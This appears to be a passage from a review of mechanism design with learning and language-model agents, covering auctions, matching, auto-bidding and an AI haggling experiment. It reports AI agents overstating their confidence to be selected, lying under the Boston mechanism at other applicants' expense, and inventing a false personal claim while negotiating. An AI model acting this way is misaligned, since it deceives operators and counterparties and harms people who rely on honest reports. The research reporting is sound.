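The result reverses in a first-price auction for one item. If the stronger agent wins at 0.3, the weaker agent, with a declared value of 0.5, could profit by bidding 0.31. It learns this from its record and raises its bids until the price reaches about 0.5. The stronger agent learns not to bid much higher, because the winner pays its own bid. The final price is about what honest bidding in a second-price auction would produce, so the users are in effect in a second-price auction and have no reason to misreport their values.

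Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two agents with fixed values and bids that move in small steps, provided both agents are mean-based and their bids settle into a stable long-run pattern. Based on their simulations, Kolumbus and Nisan suspect that the result holds for multiplicative weights without the last condition, but they have not proved it.

Low learning regret alone would not be enough. Suppose two agents with values of 1 always bid the same amount as each other, drawn with equal probability from 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, and each wins half the time. Each earns about 0.271 per auction. An agent that always bid just above 0.73 would win every auction but earn just under 0.27, and other fixed bids do no better. Neither agent therefore has any learning regret, yet the seller receives about 0.46 on average instead of 1. Agents could reach this pattern if their designers built it in. The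 later discussion of collusion covers learning algorithms that keep prices away from competitive levels.

Honest instructions also stop being optimal when the auction sells two advertising slots and the top one brings twice as many clicks as the bottom one. Suppose two users each value a click at 1, and the winner of each slot pays their own bid per click. If both are honest, the seller receives 31% of the total value. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one user declares the highest value allowed and the other declares about 0.54. The seller's share then falls to 11%, and the users keep the rest.

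The high declarer earns 0.83 and the other earns 0.5, so each would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both exaggerate, both lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan's formula for how the agents bid in this auction matches their simulations, but they have not proved that the agents will always bid this way. Search engines usually sell several slots on a page, so the favourable result for one slot is a weak reason to expect honest instructions there.

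Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), finds similar incentives outside auctions. In one class of games, a user has an action that is best whatever the others do, and the agent reliably learns to play it. The user can still gain by misreporting if the rival's agent would respond to a different action in a way that is better for the user. In one example, this user gets a payoff of 2 when both users report honestly. If both misreport, their payoffs come close to 3 and 4, which is better for both.

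Misreporting can also hurt everyone who does it. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 0.5 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both firms declare their costs honestly, each firm's agent learns to produce 1/6 and earns about 0.028. If one firm declares a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to about 0.031. But the rival has the same incentive, and in the equilibrium of the meta-game both declare a cost of 0.4 and earn only 0.02. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.6. A third class, in which the players' interests are opposed, also gives users reasons to misreport.

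### Selling to a predictable learner

A seller can exploit a learning agent too. Braverman and colleagues study a seller who knows that the buyer's program is mean-based. Suppose the seller offers an item in each of 1,200 rounds, and the item is worth 1 to the user in half of the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 4 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns an average of 1 per round, or 1,200 in total.

The seller instead gives the item away in the first 600 sales and charges 4 in the last 600. The program can accept or decline each offer. It keeps a separate record for each value and goes on accepting as long as accepting has earned more in total than declining.

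| User's value | Gain per free sale | Gain per sale at a price of 4 | When the program stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Never |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | At the end, when its total gain reaches zero |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | After sale 800 |

In sales 601 to 800, the program always buys, and the seller receives 800. In the remaining 400 sales, it buys only when the value is 2 or 4, which is half the time, and the seller receives another 800. The total is 1,600, a third more than the best fixed price would earn.

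With a value of 2, the program ends with a total gain of zero, which is what it would have earned by always declining. Its learning regret is therefore zero, so it has met its guarantee. The seller can take almost all of the buyer's value by offering more options and timing the free and expensive periods differently for each. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several buyers.

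Braverman and colleagues argue that a sensible buyer might keep paying 4 for something worth 2, because its program has no advance information about how the sales will go and cannot distinguish permanently high prices from a passing anomaly. Making the operator commit to its rules would not prevent the trick, since the seller can fix the whole schedule before the first sale. Publishing the schedule would help only if the user or the program acted on it.

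Better algorithms can protect the buyer. With a value of 2, the program would have gained by copying its behaviour at a value of 1 and stopping after sale 800. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also avoids this kind of regret, and prove that a seller facing it can earn essentially no more than by charging the best fixed price. Forbidding bids above the user's value helps less. In the example, the seller could still earn about 1,400 with a first-price auction whose minimum price starts at 2 and drops to 1 after 400 sales. With a value of 4, the program would keep paying 2 to the end, because its early wins keep the total for that bid ahead.

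### Advertisers who state a budget or a target

Kolumbus and Nisan's users want the largest difference between value and price. Many advertisers instead ask for as much value as possible within a budget or below an average cost. As an earlier example showed, advertisers with an average-cost target can gain by overbidding in a second-price auction, as long as cheaper wins keep the average within their limit. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (2020) points out that they would therefore have a reason to overstate their target if the system bid the reported target in each auction.

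A good auto-bidder removes this reason to lie by bidding above the target in some auctions and offsetting the extra cost in others. It should rarely bid less than the target allows. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) assumes that in a second-price auction the auto-bidder never bids less than the target multiplied by the slot's value, since any slot won at or below that price keeps the average within the target.

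But several auto-bidders also respond to one another. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) calls an auction "auto-bidding incentive compatible" if advertisers do best by giving their auto-bidders their true budget or target, whichever stable outcome the auto-bidders reach. The paper shows that second-price auctions do not meet this condition.

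Their example has four slots and two advertisers, the first with a true budget of 20 and the second with a budget of 49. Each auto-bidder sets its bids by multiplying its advertiser's values by a single number, which is close to the best strategy in second-price auctions. The table shows bids the auto-bidders can settle on if the first advertiser reports a budget of 20 or 10. In each pair, the first advertiser's number comes first.

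| Slot | Values | Bids after a report of 20 | Bids after a report of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 and 1 | 1.47 and 0.91 | 2.10 and 0.22 |
| 2 | 40 and 20 | 28.00 and 18.20 | 40.00 and 4.35 |
| 3 | 30 and 25 | 21.00 and 22.75 | 30.00 and 5.43 |
| 4 | 20 and 100 | 14.00 and 91.00 | 20.00 and 21.74 |

After the honest report, the first advertiser wins slots 1 and 2, worth 42.1, for 19.11. After the false report, it wins slots 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, for 10. The second outcome is stable because the first auto-bidder now bids 30 for slot 3. The rival already pays 20 for slot 4, so winning slot 3 as well would bring its total to 50, just over its budget. The rival's losing bids can therefore stay low, and they set the prices that the first advertiser pays.

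The same division of slots is also stable after an honest report of 20, if the rival's bids are low enough. The advertiser therefore gains from lying only if honesty would have led the auto-bidders to the worse outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues find that, in their general model of two advertisers, whenever one outcome rewards a lower report, another does not. They show that honesty is not guaranteed to be best, but not how often advertisers would gain by lying.

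The problem goes beyond second-price auctions. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that advertisers can have reason to lie to their auto-bidders in any auction that is truthful for profit-maximisers, always sells the slot, treats the bidders alike and depends only on the relative size of their bids. First-price auctions have the same problem when an auto-bidder can choose each bid separately, because it will bid just enough to beat the rival for every slot worth buying. When each slot is a tiny part of the market, this produces the same winners and prices as a second-price auction, and so the same reasons to lie. *LLM-Auction* found that first-price auctions reward honest value-maximisers, but in that setting the advertisers report to the auction directly.

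If first-price auto-bidders must instead multiply all their values by the same number, honest reporting is optimal. Raising one advertiser's budget then leads every auto-bidder to bid at least as much as before, so prices don't fall and only that advertiser can win more. However, an advertiser may get around the restriction by splitting a campaign into several, each with its own budget. Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that honesty is optimal for two advertisers whose values for the slots are closely enough aligned, which suggests that strong competition for every slot reduces the gain from lying. An advertiser who uses a target to guard against changing reserve prices, as Mehta and Perlroth suggest, therefore still has to decide which target to report.

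### Randomised auctions for learning agents

When users report a value, the seller can change the auction so that losing agents keep learning. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) prove that Kolumbus and Nisan's problem affects truthful auctions without randomness in general. The losing agent learns to bid honestly if its learning rate is much higher than the winner's, but otherwise its average bid stays below its value. A seller can't count on the losing bidder having the faster agent.

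A proposed remedy is an auction in which an honest bid earns strictly more than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. One example, the staircase auction, picks one of two bidders at random and gives that bidder the item with a probability equal to their bid, which must be between 0 and 1. A bidder who bids b wins with probability b/2 and pays b²/4 on average, which makes an honest bid optimal. If the item is worth 0.5 to the bidder, an honest bid earns 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.0625 on average, a bid of 0.4 earns 0.06, and a bid of 0 earns nothing. These earnings are the same whatever the rival bids, so the agent learns to bid 0.5.

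The staircase auction is a poor way to sell things. When two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.5, it leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time, gives it to the weaker bidder another quarter of the time, and earns 0.31 on average, compared with 0.5 from a second-price auction with honest bids. The seller can limit these losses by using the staircase auction only a small share of the time and the second-price auction otherwise, since honest bidding is still strictly best under the mixture.

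The loss compared with honest second-price bidding is smaller if the seller runs the staircase auction only until the agents have learned, and then switches to second-price auctions. It then grows roughly with the square root of the number of auctions, instead of its three-quarter power. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of about 32,000 over a million auctions. The seller must fix the date of the switch in advance, so that it doesn't depend on the bids.

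In such auctions, a user's gain from misreporting to their own agent shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows. The proof holds only for mean-based agents that never bid above their users' values, and only if those values stay the same. Aggarwal and colleagues note that agents also learn to bid honestly in ordinary second-price auctions if the values change from one auction to the next, because the ranking of the bidders then changes too. The remedy is therefore most useful where the same bidder would otherwise always win. Bidders also have to trust the operator's random draws, and there is no corresponding guarantee for advertisers with budgets or targets. Alimohammadi and colleagues' negative result covers some randomised auctions.

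Aggarwal and colleagues cite experiments with Q-learning, which updates only its estimate for the action just taken. The agents learned to bid honestly in second-price auctions and kept prices low in first-price ones. Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite for one item, so a platform can't choose the better payment rule without knowing how its bidders' software learns.

### Mediating the choice of agent

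Users also choose which agent to deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a meta-game. They propose a mediator, such as the platform, that could forbid some agents, subsidise others, recommend combinations of agents or control what information users receive before they choose.

In one of their examples, two firms choose whether their negotiating agents will use free-form language or a structured format. If both choose language, the first firm earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed. If their choices differ, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses language while the other does not. Each firm then does best by choosing language whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

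Another test of mediation uses data from bargaining between language-model agents, where two users each choose one of 13 models. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium has one user choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both users to a set of Google's Gemini models raises their combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for users who both comply, raises it by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original payoff, so most of the gain would remain after subtracting them.

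The restriction works only if the mediator also excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stays on the list, both users may choose it and end up worse off than with no restriction. The mediator therefore needs accurate payoffs for every pair of models, and would have to measure them again as models change. The models in these results are from early 2025 or before.

Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can stifle innovation, take an advantage away from one user or harm outsiders such as the developers of excluded models. Auctions add two problems. A platform that sells its own models has a commercial reason to find that a restricted list is best. A mediator that maximises the users' combined payoff may do so at the seller's expense. Users gain in this way in Kolumbus and Nisan's two-slot auction, where they keep 89% of the value.

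### Simple learners and language models

The definition of the meta-game carries over to agents built on language models, because it requires only that agents choose their actions using the history of play and what their users told them. The predictions about prices may not carry over, because they depend on learning rules such as multiplicative weights, which favour bids with better records. A language model's outputs aren't guaranteed to have low regret. Its parameters may stay fixed throughout the auctions, so that it adapts only through the record of past results in its prompt. Madmon and Tennenholtz's data show what pairs of models earn on average, but not whether the models learn from one sale to the next as a no-regret algorithm would.

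Kolumbus and Nisan point out that a regret-minimising agent never sets out to reward or punish a rival, because it has no model of how the rival will react. A user who wants such an agent to bid aggressively now so that the rival's agent gives up has to lie to it about the value. With a language-model agent, the user can state the true value and ask for that strategy directly, though the agent may carry it out badly.

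## Whether language models play truthfully and bargain well

A strategyproof rule protects a user only if the user's agent determines that an honest report is best and what that report is. A multiplicative-weights program finds its bid by trial over many auctions, but a language model usually reads a description of the rules and decides once, so its choice can depend on how the description presents them.

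### When honesty is obviously safe

Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values an item at 10. Against any one set of rival bids, bidding 10 does at least as well as bidding 8, but to see this the bidder has to compare the two bids in each situation separately. A bidder who compares results from different situations may wrongly prefer 8. For example, a bid of 10 gains nothing if a rival bids more, while a bid of 8 gains 10 if nobody else bids.

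An ascending clock auction, in which the price rises in steps and each bidder says at every step whether they are staying, removes the need to think about rivals. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10. When the price is 6, quitting brings 0, and staying with the plan to quit at 10 brings at least 0. When the price reaches 10, quitting brings 0 and staying brings at most 0.

The economist Shengwu Li turned this difference into a definition in 2017. Take any point at which an honest participant and a dishonest one would first act differently. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, from that point on, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of the deviation:

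min over r of U(honest, r) ≥ max over r of U(deviation, r)

Here r stands for anything the other participants might still do. Ordinary strategyproofness is weaker because it compares honesty and the deviation only for the same r. The clock auction meets the stronger condition and the sealed second-price auction does not, although both give the item to the same bidder at the same price when everyone is honest.

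### Language models and human bidders

People play the two formats differently. In Li's laboratory experiment, about half of the bidders in the sealed version bid their value and about 40% bid more. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models make the same mistakes. The latest version, from September 2026, covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini and the small model Llama-3-8B. Each model was given a value for the item and told to maximise its expected profit, in seven auction settings that economists had already run with people. The experiments included more than 1,000 auctions and cost less than $400, apart from the comparisons between models.

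Error here is the average distance between a bid and the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. People's error was 5.6% in second-price auctions and 24.8% in first-price auctions, where the best bid depends on guesses about rivals. In another setting, their error was 9.3% with sealed second-price bids, 5.8% in a clock auction, and 3.5% in a clock auction that also showed when rivals quit. These figures are approximate because the original studies published only summary statistics, from which Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct the bids.

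GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini matched the human ranking of auction formats on the main points. First-price auctions were harder for them than second-price ones, and the clock format reduced errors for every model with enough clock data to judge. But the direction of the errors often differed. In second-price auctions, people mostly bid too much, while GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama mostly bid too little. Only Claude mostly overbid as people did. A platform therefore can't rely on a language model to predict how customers will bid, though it may learn which of two formats they will find harder.

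GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory recommends when each bidder knew their own value. It did less well when the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only an estimate of that value, as in a sale of drilling rights. The winner of such an auction tends to be whoever overestimated most, a problem called the winner's curse. The curse was worse for all five models in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as it is for people.

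### One rule, several descriptions

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, kept the auction rule fixed and varied how they presented it to the model. Three bidders drew values between 0 and 49 dollars and competed for one item, either with sealed second-price bids or in a clock auction where the price rose 50 cents at a time. Bidders in the clock auction could not see when rivals quit. The sealed-bid baseline had 150 bids per model. The table gives the average difference between bid and value, in dollars.

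| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Small errors of this kind cost a bidder little. A bidder with a value of $34 who faces two honest rivals gains about $5.46 on average by bidding $34. Bidding $3.30 too low reduces this gain by only about $0.14, because the error matters only when the best rival bid falls between $30.70 and $34. Bidding $10 too low reduces it by about $1.14, or a fifth, and some of the sealed bids were $10 to $20 off. The clock auction mostly eliminated these large errors.

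Changing the format may be impractical, so Zhu and colleagues also tried adding explanations to the sealed auction. In one, they wrote that the bid decides only between two outcomes, winning at the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing. This reduced the average absolute error from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter statement that the bid determines whether you win but not what you pay reduced it to $1.95. Both effects are statistically significant when tested alone but narrowly miss the 5% threshold after a correction for all 20 prompts in the experiment.

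Other additions to the prompt made the bids worse. Asking the models what they expected the other players to do raised the average error from 3.16 to 3.93, and telling them to behave like someone who avoids risk raised it to 4.71. Users may well tell an agent to be careful with their money. But honest bidding is best in this auction even for a cautious bidder, so the instruction makes the user miss items worth buying without reducing any risk.

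The models wrote a short plan before each bid. The most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which is the logic of a different type of auction. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. The plans predicted the bids well but were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped. The two successful explanations hardly changed what the models wrote about the rules, while a prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43% without a detectable overall improvement in the bids. Supervisors of such an agent should therefore check its bids against the user's value rather than rely on how well it explains itself.

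Newer models need less help. Under the standard description of a second-price auction, bids by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by an average of 3 cents. Two of them did worse under a menu description, a format economists developed to help people see that honest bidding is safe. It told bidders that their "price to win" was the highest bid placed by anyone else, and that they would pay this price if they bid more. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.70 dollars and Gemini's from 0.12 to 2.24 dollars, while the two GPT-5 models did not change. In 145 of its plans, Claude had worked out the best bid for a first-price auction, which is two-thirds of the value when there are three bidders. Against honest rivals in a second-price auction, that bid gives up about a quarter of the expected gain.

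Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, also found that honesty depended on the model. They ran sealed-bid auctions between agents over Agent2Agent, a protocol Google announced in 2025 that lets one organisation's agent delegate to or negotiate with another's. The auctions used a rule of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves type, which makes it optimal to bid one's true value. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in one of its 30, though its bids were close to its true value. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the inexact bids did not reduce efficiency.

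Protocols like Agent2Agent specify how messages travel and leave the strategy to the agents. Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. The software cannot catch a dishonest bid that follows the rules, because it would need to know the agent's true value, which is in the agent's private instructions.

### School places

Studies of deferred acceptance also differ on how honestly models play. Zhu and colleagues had the same four older models act as pupils. Each market had four pupils and four schools with one place each, and the researchers aimed for 50 markets per model and condition. The prompt named the procedure, explained its steps, and gave the pupil's true ranking and priority at each school. It also mentioned which schools most applicants seemed to favour, which a pupil who understands the procedure can ignore.

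All four models sometimes submitted false rankings. Zhu and colleagues measure error as the share of pairs of schools that a ranking puts in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring schools gives an error of about 17%. Every false ranking has at least one wrong pair, so the share of false rankings is at most six times the average error. The table includes this upper limit.

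| Model | Pairs in the wrong order | False rankings, at most | Pairs in the wrong order after an explanation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.8% | 35% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.6% | 46% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6% | 16% | 1.4% |

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played much more honestly. Their markets had five applicants and five places. They described each market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, used five sets of preferences, and ran 100 trials of every combination. Under deferred acceptance, honesty was close to 100% in most combinations. In the two sets of preferences that allow the best comparison with a human experiment, the models submitted their exact true ranking 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people.

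The studies disagree partly because they count differently. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4o misreported, but at least about 94% of its rankings must have been fully honest, which is close to the 95% that Hoshino and colleagues report as a success. The studies do differ over the other models, especially Gemini 2.0 Flash, which may have misreported nearly half the time.

Differences between the models most likely explain the rest. Hoshino and colleagues used later models, and later models were also much more accurate in Zhu and colleagues' auctions. The agents in the matching study sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt gave neither, so they seem to have recognised the procedure from their training data. The older models misreported even though their prompts named the mechanism.

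In each study, changing the wording of the prompt also changed how the same model played. Telling Zhu and colleagues' models that a rejection only sends them on to the next school reduced the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking them to think one step ahead about being rejected raised it to 7.8%. In Hoshino and colleagues' markets, GPT-5.2 misreported more often when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were the same. Hoshino and colleagues took their instructions for deferred acceptance from the human experiment, whereas Zhu and colleagues wrote their own and added the hint about popular schools.

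Payoffs are a less likely cause, because the agents in both studies worked from a ranking and had nothing of their own at stake. The role of information is harder to judge. Hoshino and colleagues told every agent everyone's preferences, which gives an agent more to scheme with but also lets it check that a lie would gain nothing. Neither study ran the later models on Zhu and colleagues' prompts, so the effects of model and wording can't be separated.

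Zhu and colleagues also tried to make deferred acceptance obviously strategyproof. This is possible only for some priorities, including those in their markets, where every school ranked the same two pupils above the other two. Instead of submitting rankings, a pupil with top priority somewhere answers whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. If they say yes, the place is final. If they honestly say no, they are guaranteed a place at least as good. GPT-4o and Gemini answered every question correctly, Gemma made 3 mistakes in 210 decisions, and Claude made 16 in 194. These error rates are per answer and the earlier ones are per pair of schools, so they do not show whether the simpler questions helped. The evidence that obvious strategyproofness helps language models therefore comes from the clock auction.

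Hoshino and colleagues also compared other procedures. In one, applicants choose in a random order, and both models were honest 99–100% of the time, compared with 40–60% for people in earlier experiments. Top trading cycles, which in effect lets applicants trade their priorities, is also strategyproof, but Gemini was typically honest in only 70–90% of cases. Evidently, a model may not be honest when a procedure is hard to work through, even if honesty is provably the best strategy.

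### Exploiting the Boston mechanism

Capable models lie when it benefits them. Under the Boston mechanism, Hoshino and colleagues' agents often misreported their preferences, and those that did frequently got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Others lost places as a result. People in laboratory experiments also misreport under this mechanism, but Hoshino and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely find the best lie, even with practice.

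If some families had agents this good at manipulating the system, families without them would be at a greater disadvantage than Boston's less strategic families were in 2001. The experiment probably overstates the danger, since its agents knew every other applicant's preferences and every school's priorities. A real agent would have to estimate demand from past years.

The models were less skilled at a subtler manipulation. A variant of deferred acceptance reruns the procedure after cancelling claims that blocked other applicants without helping the person who made them. This gives some applicants better places, but in rare situations an applicant can gain by lying. In an experiment with people, honesty was higher under this variant, at about 70%, than under ordinary deferred acceptance. Among the models, it was lower under the variant, at 87%, than under the ordinary version, at 95%. Their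 lies under the variant often left them worse off. A district that adopted the variant because people are more honest under it could find that AI agents lie more often than they would under the ordinary version.

### When confidence decides who gets the work

Some mechanisms collect answers and confidence estimates from agents instead of bids or rankings. A multi-agent system, for example, may forward only the answers with the highest reported confidence. An agent that benefits from being selected then has a reason to overstate its confidence.

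Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether language models exaggerate their confidence to get selected. They used groups of six agents, two each from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some groups searched the web to answer 200 queries, and others diagnosed 50 database faults. The system selected two agents each time. The researchers kept each agent's answer and original confidence fixed, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under announced payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, agents reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when asked neutrally. Of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating, 95.8% did.

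Forecasters have long used scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. The Brier score used here is 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if not. An agent whose true belief is q loses (r − q)² on average by reporting r instead of q, so it scores best by reporting its true belief. Adding this score to the payoff reduced the exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

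For example, suppose three agents believe their answers are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, two of them will be selected, and selection is worth 0.05. If the least confident agent reports 0.75, it displaces the agent at 0.7. Its expected score falls by 0.15² = 0.0225, but it gains 0.05 from being selected. Weighting the score more heavily would stop this lie, but an agent just below the cutoff needs only a tiny exaggeration, which barely lowers its score.

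A simple solution is to deduct the 0.05 from whoever is selected, so that only the score remains and the lying agent loses 0.0225. Zhou and colleagues add a Clarke-Groves charge. A selected agent receives 1 if its answer proves right and pays the reported value it displaced. The lying agent expects to receive 0.6 and pays 0.7, so it loses another 0.1, for a total loss of 0.1225. The operator can verify a random sample of answers, including those it did not select, and scale up the verified payments to match, multiplying them by ten if it checks one answer in ten. Average payoffs stay the same, but individual ones vary more.

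In the next experiment, the agents could consult a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. Still, 75.3% crossed the cutoff when their payoff was just the score plus the benefit of selection. Deducting the benefit reduced this to 2.1%, and the full design, which added a further charge, reduced it to 0.8%. However, the full design selected exactly the pair that honest reports would have selected in 85.5% of cases, compared with 92.5% for the simpler design.

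With that tool, an agent only needs to pick the largest number, which is easier than understanding the mechanism. The design also depends on the operator knowing exactly what selection is worth to each agent. That is plausible inside one company's system, where the operator may assign that value itself. But an outside supplier's agent might also gain later business or a reputation from being selected, and if the operator's deduction is too small, the agent again benefits from exaggerating near the cutoff.

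### Project Deal

The experiments so far provide little evidence of how well agents represent their users, because the researchers gave each agent its user's value or ranking. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the agents had to find out what their users wanted. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco, each with a $100 budget, for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then listed goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

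Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, in which people exchanged the actual goods after the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which run was real only after answering a survey. Unlike the agents in Magentic Marketplace, which usually accepted the first offer, these agents made counteroffers. One agent, told to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, got the price of a folding bike reduced from $75 to $65.

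Opus, the stronger model, did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku, and the average participant took part in five or six. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice over the four runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each gap was more than a tenth of a typical price. In one case, Opus sold a broken bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell an item at all, but this difference was not statistically significant.

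The model mattered more than the instructions, and telling a weak agent to be tougher did not make up for its weakness. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. The remaining difference was not significant, and buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay less.

The people with weaker agents did not appear to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 out of 7 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four runs, 17 of them preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. In an ordinary market, people would not see the deals a different agent would have made for them.

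This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, a moderate preference for Opus would be hard to detect, and someone may reasonably prefer a set of goods that cost a few dollars more. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. The price comparison also covers only completed deals, which were not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of its price advantage came from search rather than bargaining.

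The agents represented their users imperfectly. One judged a person's tastes well but bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, which he did not need. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely claimed to have just moved house. Anthropic attributes such inventions to the model playing the part of a person online. The later discussion of deception covers agents that mislead the other side to benefit their user.

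The participants were volunteers from one office, trading second-hand goods with colleagues they would see again, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Strangers with more money at stake would probably bargain harder, which could widen the gap between models. Anthropic makes and sells both models, so it has an interest in showing the value of the more expensive one. The models date from late 2025, and a test of newer ones might find a smaller gap if the cheaper models have become good enough for this kind of haggling.

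Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and other researchers that also linked larger models to better bargaining. It cites another 2025 study, by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that users' prompts and demographic characteristics affect how their agents perform. So weak instructions may do harm elsewhere, even though they did none in Project Deal.

Later experiments examine the format of the negotiation but do not repeat Project Deal's comparison of strong and weak agents. Albayaydh and Zhao found that two models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of free-form negotiations, and in every negotiation when they had to exchange structured offers. A high rate of agreement does not show that either user got a good deal. With three agents, only 4.2% of attempts to divide goods fairly produced a usable result.

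Hoshino and colleagues compared negotiation with deferred acceptance, a central matching procedure. In one version of the negotiation, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash agents met in random pairs for up to 30 rounds and could apply, talk or withdraw. At most 60% of the trials in any setting ended in a stable match, in which no applicant and school or employer would both rather have each other than what they got. Letting applicants choose whom to approach improved the results, and in a few settings nearly every match was stable. Under deferred acceptance, each applicant's agent submitted a single list, and at least 86% of trials in every setting produced a stable match.

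## Collusion, false identities and deception by AI participants

Under a strategyproof rule, no bidder can gain by lying on its own, but two bidders can still gain by acting together, and one bidder can gain by posing as two. In the second-price auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, suppose the first bidder pays the second 1 to stay out. The price falls from 7 to 4, so the first bidder gains 5 instead of 3, the second gains 1 instead of nothing, and the seller loses 3.

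The second-price rule makes it safe for each bidder to bid honestly, but it also makes a bidding ring like this one stable. If the second bidder takes the money and bids anyway, it can win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. In a first-price auction the same agreement is easy to break, because the first bidder would bid just over 4 and the second could bid 5, win and gain 2.

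### Agreements, threats and mistakes

Participants can reach similar results without any agreement. Most of the research concerns sellers who set prices, where a price above the competitive level corresponds to a low bid in an auction. An agreement is the simplest cause of high prices, and the one that competition law usually targets. Sellers can also collude tacitly, keeping prices high without communicating because each has learned that a cut brings a price war. Prices can also stay high because the sellers' software has learned poorly and has not found that a cut would raise profits.

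Many experiments use the same simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Customers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and the share that buys from firm 1 at prices p₁ and p₂ is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ].

The table gives the profits per round with 100 customers.

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
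|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.93, the monopoly price | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.65, firm 2 stays at 1.93 | 41.3 | 19.3 |

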